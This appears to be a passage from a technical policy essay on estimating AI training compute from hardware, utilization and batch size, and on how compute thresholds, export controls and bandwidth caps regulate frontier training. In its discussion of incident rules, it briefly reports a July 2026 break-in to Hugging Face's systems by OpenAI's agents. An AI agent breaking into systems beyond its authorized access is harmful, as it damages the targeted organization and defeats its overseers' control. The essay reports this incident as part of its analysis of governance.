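The 80% figure describes a company that concentrates its chips on a single run, and recent evidence suggests that companies normally devote a far smaller share to one run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (90% range 1.3 to 2.2 million) and Anthropic about 1.2 million (0.8 to 1.7 million). These totals cover research, training and serving customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from several cloud providers, so the totals are weak evidence of how many chips share a network.

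OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between serving customers and research and development (R&D). Anthropic's spending leaned somewhat more towards R&D. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 R&D compute at $4.1 billion and, from press reports of its revenue and profit margin, infers another $2.7 billion for serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

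R&D compute isn't all training compute either. Developers also use it for small-scale experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu compared R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind released models:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
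| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. The OpenAI figure excludes what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", the trial runs that prepare for the final one. All the shares measure money. The final runs' share of operations is probably higher, because experiments usually keep GPUs less busy than final runs do.

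Suppose a company uses half of its compute for R&D, and a tenth of that for the final training runs of released models. Those runs then use 5% of its compute over a year. Even if all of that went to one 90-day run, the run would occupy only 20% of the fleet. A forecaster who assumed 80% would overestimate the run's compute fourfold, even with correct assumptions about the hardware.

A company's GPU fleet can also grow without a matching increase in the size of its training runs. Epoch AI notes that growth in training compute slowed around the time of GPT-5, which used less compute than GPT-4.5, while companies kept building data centers. It expects the extra capacity to allow a rapid catch-up later. If a company uses only a small share of its chips for a single run today, that is therefore weak evidence about the largest run it could attempt if it concentrated them.

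### Anthropic's figures for Claude

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, said that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 operations, many of them considerably less, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Outsiders rarely get such figures to check their estimates against. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning.

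Anthropic's estimated 1.2 million H100-equivalents match the peak compute of the two hypothetical clusters, so they could deliver about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP would take 2.7% of that. By the cost formula, it would need about 70 million H100-hours, or $140 million at $2 per hour. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

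Kaplan credits algorithmic progress for the low totals (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Better algorithms explain how Anthropic could train strong models with less compute, but they would also make estimates of compute based on a model's abilities unreliable. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. On an Anthropic capability index, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127, although the two had almost the same loss after pre-training (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137.

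Nesov's own revision shows how several ordinary errors can add up. He had guessed that an Opus 4 model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Replying to backslashN, he lowered several of his assumptions:

| Assumption | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| GPUs used, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |

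By the 6-FLOP rule, the earlier model would have needed 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP and the revised one 7.3 × 10^25, about a quarter as much. The hardware estimates give the same ratio, since half as many GPUs at half the speed do a quarter of the work. He had estimated the model's size from what Anthropic charges and earns for running it, assuming the GPUs serving customers reach 60 to 70% utilization. At about 40% utilization, the same prices imply a smaller model. These are guesses about one family of models, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed them.

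None of this is evidence that slow networks limited Anthropic. The 10^26 figure is delivered compute, not effective compute, so wasted data couldn't explain the overestimates. A GPU performs the same operations whether or not the batch is too large. Domain size could lower that figure only indirectly, by reducing utilization or by leading the company to use fewer GPUs for a run.

### The size of each correction

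Anyone starting from a company's total GPU count first needs to know how many of those GPUs worked on the run. This correction is usually the largest. The table gives the factor by which ignoring each correction could inflate an estimate.

| Correction | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fleet in the run | 5 to 37 | One run at 20% of a fleet, or a 10^26 FLOP Claude model at 2.7% |
| Utilization | 2.3 to 8 | Llama 3.1 405B at 43% of peak, or the whole Beam run at 13% |
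| Batch waste in published runs | 1.1 to 1.5 | Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, by the fits for dense models |
| Batch waste on 1.2 million H100s | 1.4 to 4 | Eight servers per sequence, or one |

Forecasters rarely ignore utilization, so their error is smaller than the table suggests. Someone who assumes 40% utilization for a run that achieved 13% overestimates the run's compute threefold. Confusing number formats can cause as large an error, since Rubin's peak speed is more than four times as high in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

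The first correction is unnecessary if the forecaster knows which cluster trained the model and for how long. Utilization then becomes the largest uncertainty. Batch waste is the smallest of the three for every published run, but it is the only one that grows automatically as a developer adds GPUs.

### When domain size would change a forecast

Domain size begins to matter when the batch floor exceeds the batch size at which the run needs 20% more data. Solving the floor formula for the number of GPUs shows when this happens. The table uses Zhang's fit, 8,192-token sequences and a layout in which all GPUs in a domain share each sequence.

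| Minimum data | Eight-GPU servers | 72-GPU racks |
|---|---|---|
| 15.6 trillion tokens | 28,000 GPUs | 250,000 GPUs |
| 140 trillion tokens | 77,000 GPUs | 690,000 GPUs |

A run with fewer GPUs than these limits loses little to an oversized batch, so its forecast needs a realistic utilization but no further correction for domain size. Above the limits, the forecast depends on whether the developer can split sequences across domains. With eight-GPU servers, splitting each sequence across eight of them would raise the limits to about 220,000 and 620,000 GPUs. If each GPU processes whole sequences, as in DeepSeek-V3's layout, the limits are an eighth of those in the first column, regardless of domain size.

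Converting a fleet into H100-equivalents leaves out the information needed for this test. The unit measures peak speed, so the two hypothetical clusters both count as about 1.2 million. The conversion is suitable for estimating how much compute a company has for all its work. Epoch AI uses such totals to show that the leading developers together probably have less than half of the world's AI compute, a comparison that domain size doesn't affect. Domain size does matter when a forecaster assumes that one training run can use the whole amount.

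The effect could be largest in forecasts for the end of the decade. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that chip production by 2030 could support a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP on the equivalent of 100 million H100s. Such a cluster would have a floor of about 100 billion tokens if it were built from eight-GPU servers. If it were built from racks as fast as NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, it would need about 340,000 of them and have a floor of 2.8 billion tokens.

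At 20 tokens per parameter, that run would train on about 1.7 quadrillion tokens, and Zhang's fit would give a B_crit of about 1.3 billion. The racks would then need about three times the minimum data, and the eight-GPU servers about 80 times. Sharing each sequence among eight racks would reduce the racks' requirement to about 1.3 times the minimum. The fit is a very weak guide here because this run is 70,000 times as long as the longest one it was based on, but by this calculation even 72-GPU racks may be too small for one run on 100 million H100-equivalents unless developers can split sequences between them.

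## What this means for laws that set compute thresholds

Laws and proposals for controlling large training runs use different measures of compute. Slow networks and oversized batches affect each measure differently.

| What the rule measures | Examples | Effect of GPUs waiting | Effect of an oversized batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations performed in training | EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Fewer operations in the same time | More operations for the same model quality |
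| Peak speed of a cluster | US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | None | None |
| Performance of one chip | US export controls | None | None |
| GPU-hours or money | New York's original bill, proposed audits | More hours and dollars for the same training | More hours and dollars for the same model quality |

### Rules that count operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* locates this figure in Article 51(2). Developers of such models have to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and protect them against theft and attack, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose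 a systemic risk even though it is above the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). But since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

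California's threshold is ten times as high. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025)). The law applies to anyone who has trained or begun training such a model, with additional duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

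The governor signed the final amendments to New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The original bill covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. Lawmakers replaced this test with California's definition (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois has also enacted a frontier model law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

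The EU, California and New York thresholds all count the operations actually performed in training. If GPUs wait on the network, they perform fewer operations per day, so a run of a given length is less likely to cross a threshold. An oversized batch makes crossing more likely, because the run needs more tokens to reach the same loss. Suppose a developer could reach a certain loss with 9 × 10^24 FLOP on 72-GPU racks, but needs a larger batch and 20% more tokens on eight-GPU servers. The second run takes 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses the EU threshold of 10^25, although its model is no better.

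Unlike a compute threshold, New York's abandoned cost test would have counted GPU waiting time, because an idle GPU costs as much per hour as a busy one. At $1.50 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million with 42% utilization. A developer with higher utilization would have spent less on the same run and could have stayed outside the law, while one with 20% utilization would have spent $210 million.

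### The Commission's method for estimating compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate compute from the model or from the hardware. The first method is the 6-FLOP rule. The second uses four numbers:

**C = N × L × H × U**

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s and U is the average utilization. Estimates must be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

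A cluster of 3,000 H100s training a model for 90 days could perform 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP at its 16-bit peak, more than twice the EU threshold. The table gives this estimate adjusted for utilization figures from published runs.

| Assumed utilization | A run with similar utilization | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A.X K1, whole run | 4.6 × 10^24 | No |
| 35% | DeepSeek-V3 | 8.1 × 10^24 | No |
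| 41% | Llama 3.1 405B, full cluster | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
| 45% | Neurograf, on four GPUs | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |

The estimate crosses the threshold at 43% utilization. At 41%, the 30% margin of error extends from 6.6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the permitted error alone could put the same run above or below the threshold.

A developer can measure utilization during training, but may need the compute estimate sooner. The Act requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. A developer that plans for 35% utilization and achieves 45% could therefore learn partway through the run that it must notify the Commission. Counting parameters and tokens avoids this problem, because developers usually choose both before training starts.

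Mixing number formats or training stages in a compute estimate could cause larger errors than a poor guess at utilization. DeepSeek-V3's 35% utilization is a share of 16-bit peak speed, so multiplying it by the 8-bit peak would double the estimate. If the 3,000 GPUs spent half their time on reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and the other half at 40%, they would perform 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but assuming 40% throughout would give 9.2 × 10^24.

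The rules also differ in which operations they count. The EU counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. California's definition includes reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether that covers the model's generation of answers. In INTELLECT-2, generating answers took about 4.5 times as much compute as training on them. Counting generation would therefore multiply the reinforcement learning total by about 5.5, far more than any plausible correction for the network.

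According to Slaughter and May, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure and the model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it uses a third of that threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as the entire pre-training of DeepSeek-V3.

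### Rules on cluster capacity

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set two reporting thresholds. One covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The other covered clusters, even those not used for a large run, if their machines were in a single data center, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and had a combined peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

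In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed regulations to implement the reporting requirements. The proposal would have raised the networking threshold to 300 Gbit/s and excluded the higher speeds that vendors advertise for matrices in which half the numbers are zero, but the department never finalized it.

A cluster at the order's limit could deliver 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilization. How many GPUs this takes depends on the number format, which the order did not specify.

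| GPUs needed for 10^20 operations per second | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 51,000 | – |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 |

The H100 has no 4-bit mode. Forty Vera Rubin racks would be enough by the 4-bit figure, although developers might train on them in a number format with more bits, at a much lower speed.

The networking condition excluded computers that merely shared a building, but it didn't distinguish among modern training clusters, because an H100's adapter runs at 400 Gbit/s, above both limits. The order also counted machines connected through any chain of sufficiently fast links, regardless of how much traffic the network could carry at once. Meta's Llama 3 cluster, whose upper tier had a seventh of the bandwidth of the tier below, would have counted the same as a cluster with full bandwidth throughout.

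Domain size was not part of the test. Two clusters could each have exactly 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, one with 101,000 H100s in servers of eight and the other with 40,000 GB200 GPUs in racks of 72. In 90 days at 40% utilization, either could train a dense model on about 32 trillion tokens. With one 8,192-token sequence per domain, the H100 cluster would need batches of 103 million tokens and the GB200 cluster 4.6 million. By Zhang's fit, the H100 run would require about 50% more data than the minimum and the GB200 run about 2% more. Sharing each sequence among eight servers would reduce the H100 run's extra data to about 7%.

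The single-site condition left a larger gap. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centers would have had 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in total, but neither site would have reached the threshold, even though fast fibre can join two such sites in one synchronous run. The order's other threshold would have closed part of this gap by requiring companies to report ongoing or planned training of models with more than 10^26 operations. A company with no such run under way or planned wouldn't have had to report the two sites.

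### Export controls on interconnect

The United States has already tried to restrict AI chips by their interconnect. In October 2022, the Commerce Department issued rules requiring a license to send a chip to China if it had at least 600 GB/s of bandwidth to other chips, counting both directions, and a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. NVIDIA's A100 met both limits, with 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and a score of 4,992.

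A chip below either limit remained legal, so NVIDIA lowered the bandwidth. The A800 and H800 had the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100, but only 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

In October 2023, the department dropped the bandwidth limit because it still let China buy chips that could train advanced models. A processing score of 4,800 was now enough on its own to require a license. The department also added a limit on performance density, the score divided by the area of the chip. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small chips that were each below the main limit. NVIDIA responded with the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but has full NVLink bandwidth.

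| Chip | 16-bit TFLOP/s | NVLink GB/s, each way | FLOP per byte over NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 300 | 1,040 |
| A800 | 312 | 200 | 1,560 |
| H100 | 989 | 450 | 2,200 |
| H800 | 989 | 200 | 4,950 |
| H20 | 148 | 450 | 330 |

The two rules produced chips with opposite weaknesses. An H800 needs more than twice as much arithmetic per byte as an H100 to stay busy, while an H20 needs less than a sixth as much. Matching the H100's speed takes almost seven H20s, and using seven times as many eight-GPU servers would normally raise the batch floor sevenfold. But an H20 with 50 GB/s of scale-out bandwidth needs only about 3,000 FLOP per byte sent between servers, not far above the H100's figure for NVLink. Developers could therefore extend tensor parallelism across several H20 servers with a smaller loss of speed, which would bring the floor back down.

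The rules covered bandwidth again from April 2025, when the government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The H20 is well suited to running models, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. A few months later, the government agreed to grant licenses. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider licenses for faster chips case by case, provided they scored below 21,000 and had less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, met these limits, but the B200 did not. Late that year, Anthropic's chief executive urged the US to maintain export controls while it sought agreement with China on safety (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

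### What DeepSeek's H800 run shows

People often cite DeepSeek-V3, trained on 2,048 H800s, as proof that the bandwidth limit failed. It does show that cutting NVLink bandwidth by more than half didn't prevent a run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at about 35% utilization. DeepSeek avoided most of the performance loss by not using tensor parallelism, the method that relies most on NVLink.

A dense model would have lost more. In the earlier example of one layer of Llama 3.1 405B on eight H100s, the forward pass takes 6.6 milliseconds of arithmetic at peak speed and 2.1 milliseconds of communication. At the H800's bandwidth, communication would take 4.7 milliseconds, and the GPUs would process 23% less text per second. If the arithmetic ran at 40% of peak speed, the loss would be 12%. A developer can make up for a loss of that size by buying more chips or training a little longer.

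The run is much weaker evidence about limits on other parts of the network. The rules left the H800's scale-out bandwidth unchanged at 50 GB/s, and DeepSeek used it heavily to send tokens between servers. The run also didn't test the batch floor for 2,048 GPUs, because DeepSeek chose a batch more than seven times that size. No one has published a run of the same model on H100s, so it isn't possible to say how much of the difference between DeepSeek's and Llama's utilization came from NVLink.

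### Capping bandwidth between groups of chips

Some researchers want to limit the network instead of the chip. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), researchers at RAND, a US think tank, proposed selling chips that communicate only with a fixed set of other chips. Buyers could then run models on each group of chips but couldn't combine the groups into a large training cluster. A less strict version would let groups communicate over a slow link.

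The 535-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the discussion of reinforcement learning shows how such a cap might work. Suppose every 72-GPU rack may exchange only 1 Gbit/s with the outside world:

- **Serving users** would be unaffected. A rack that produces 100,000 tokens per second at 8 bytes per token uses less than 1% of the link.
- **Ordinary data parallelism** would be hopeless. At 2 bytes per number, sending one set of gradients takes 2.4 hours, and every step requires it.
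- **DiLoCo**, in which groups train separately and merge occasionally, would still run. With 4-bit numbers, one merge takes 36 minutes. A rack at 21.5% utilization would train on about 600 million tokens in that time, or 600 steps with a batch of a million tokens.
- **Reinforcement learning** would suffer from old answers. New weights take 2.4 hours to reach a rack, so a trainer that updates every five minutes would be almost 30 updates ahead when they arrived.

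DiLoCo works less well with such long gaps between merges and so many groups. In one test on small models, merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 100 raised the prediction error by half. A thousand racks would also process a billion tokens at every local step. A 1 Gbit/s cap would therefore make a very large run wasteful but probably not impossible. At 100 Gbit/s, the figure in Executive Order 14110, a merge would take 21 seconds, so the cap would hardly hinder DiLoCo.

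A law that caps bandwidth between domains also has to limit the size of each domain, because a large enough domain can train a model without outside links. The table shows how long one domain would take to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization.

| Domain | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| H100 server (8 GPUs) | 100 years |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 4.4 years |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 2.8 years |
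| Google TPU7x pod (9,216 chips) | 14 days |

For compute thresholds, a domain's total speed matters more than its chip count. A cap on the number of domains that worked well in 2023, when NVIDIA's standard domain was an eight-GPU server, would have become about 23 times as permissive with the GB300 rack.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence, used both kinds of limit in a draft treaty it published in November 2025. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in one place, have more than 25 Gbit/s of combined bandwidth between their servers, or work together on the same job.

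A cluster at the limit of sixteen H100s would need five years at 40% utilization to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an unmonitored cluster couldn't reach it in any useful time. A single GB300 rack is eleven times the cluster limit. The condition about working together also covers training over slow links, which a bandwidth test alone would miss. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way, across four regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

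Any such limit requires governments to check how people have wired their chips. Fibre is cheap and easy to add, so inspectors would have to keep checking for new links, or chips would have to enforce the limit themselves. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) argues that a slowdown by one country alone wouldn't work, and reviews methods for countries to verify each other's compliance.

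### Simple thresholds, network terms and capability tests

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds based on operation counts in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Developers can easily calculate training compute before a model exists, and outsiders can check the result against hardware or spending. More compute also tends to produce more capable models. Heim and Koessler recommend using the count only to select models for closer examination, because it is too crude to determine which safety measures a model needs. But Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number soon selects the wrong models.

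A network term would do little to improve a threshold based on operations. The operation count already reflects network delays, because GPUs perform no operations while they wait. Batch waste, as estimated from fits for dense models, is roughly 10 to 50% for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which is comparable to the 30% error the Commission permits. The critical batch size is also too uncertain for a regulator to calculate a reliable correction. A network term would also give companies another limit to design around, as NVIDIA did with the A800.

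Domain size matters more for rules that apply to clusters before training, or that try to separate groups of chips. A regulator could ask cluster owners to report the number of accelerators per domain, the bandwidth between domains and the links to other sites. The regulator would be safer using these facts to decide which clusters deserve attention than putting them into a legal formula, because a developer can partly overcome small domains by splitting sequences.

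The debate in late 2026 was mostly about where to set the threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He argued that it was about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models and would burden small developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). But according to Anthropic figures that Kaplan published that December, most of the company's 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so California's threshold may already be too high to cover them. Leading models now differ too much in training compute for a single threshold to cover them all and still spare small developers.

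Measuring the model avoids that problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on pre-training loss, that they wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss reflects effective training compute, because a run that wastes data on an oversized batch ends with a higher loss. But it is measured before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect anything a model gains in that stage.

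Amodei's November 2026 outline for federal legislation relies on five other tools: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. California is considering a similar approach. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and the power to order a shutdown or limit AI systems that build their successors.

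Rules triggered by incidents depend less on hardware, but someone still has to define what they cover. According to Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California concluded that the July 2026 break-in to Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 defines a reportable incident by what happened, so a different compute threshold wouldn't by itself have made the break-in reportable.

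Other proposals would regulate how a company divides its compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) suggests that companies might have to devote at least 70% to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. For a company with the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, the remaining 5% would be 60,000. A training run of that size on 72-GPU racks would be well below the point where the batch floor causes much waste. Under this proposal, the government would measure models' capabilities and adjust the percentages accordingly.

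*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how auditors could check such a division. Each company would log all its work in GPU-hours, with the type of GPU and the purpose. The paper estimates that additional safeguards could keep errors to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. A GPU that spends half its time waiting on the network uses up the allowance as fast as a busy one. A company could therefore get more training from the same allowance by buying larger scale-up domains, and auditors who looked only at GPU-hours wouldn't notice the increase.

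Legislatures have also planned for their thresholds to become outdated. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new act of the European Parliament. California's lawmakers considered letting the attorney general adjust which developers SB 53 covers, but removed that provision from the bill. According to a California Assembly analysis, the state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year, which leaves the decision to the Legislature.
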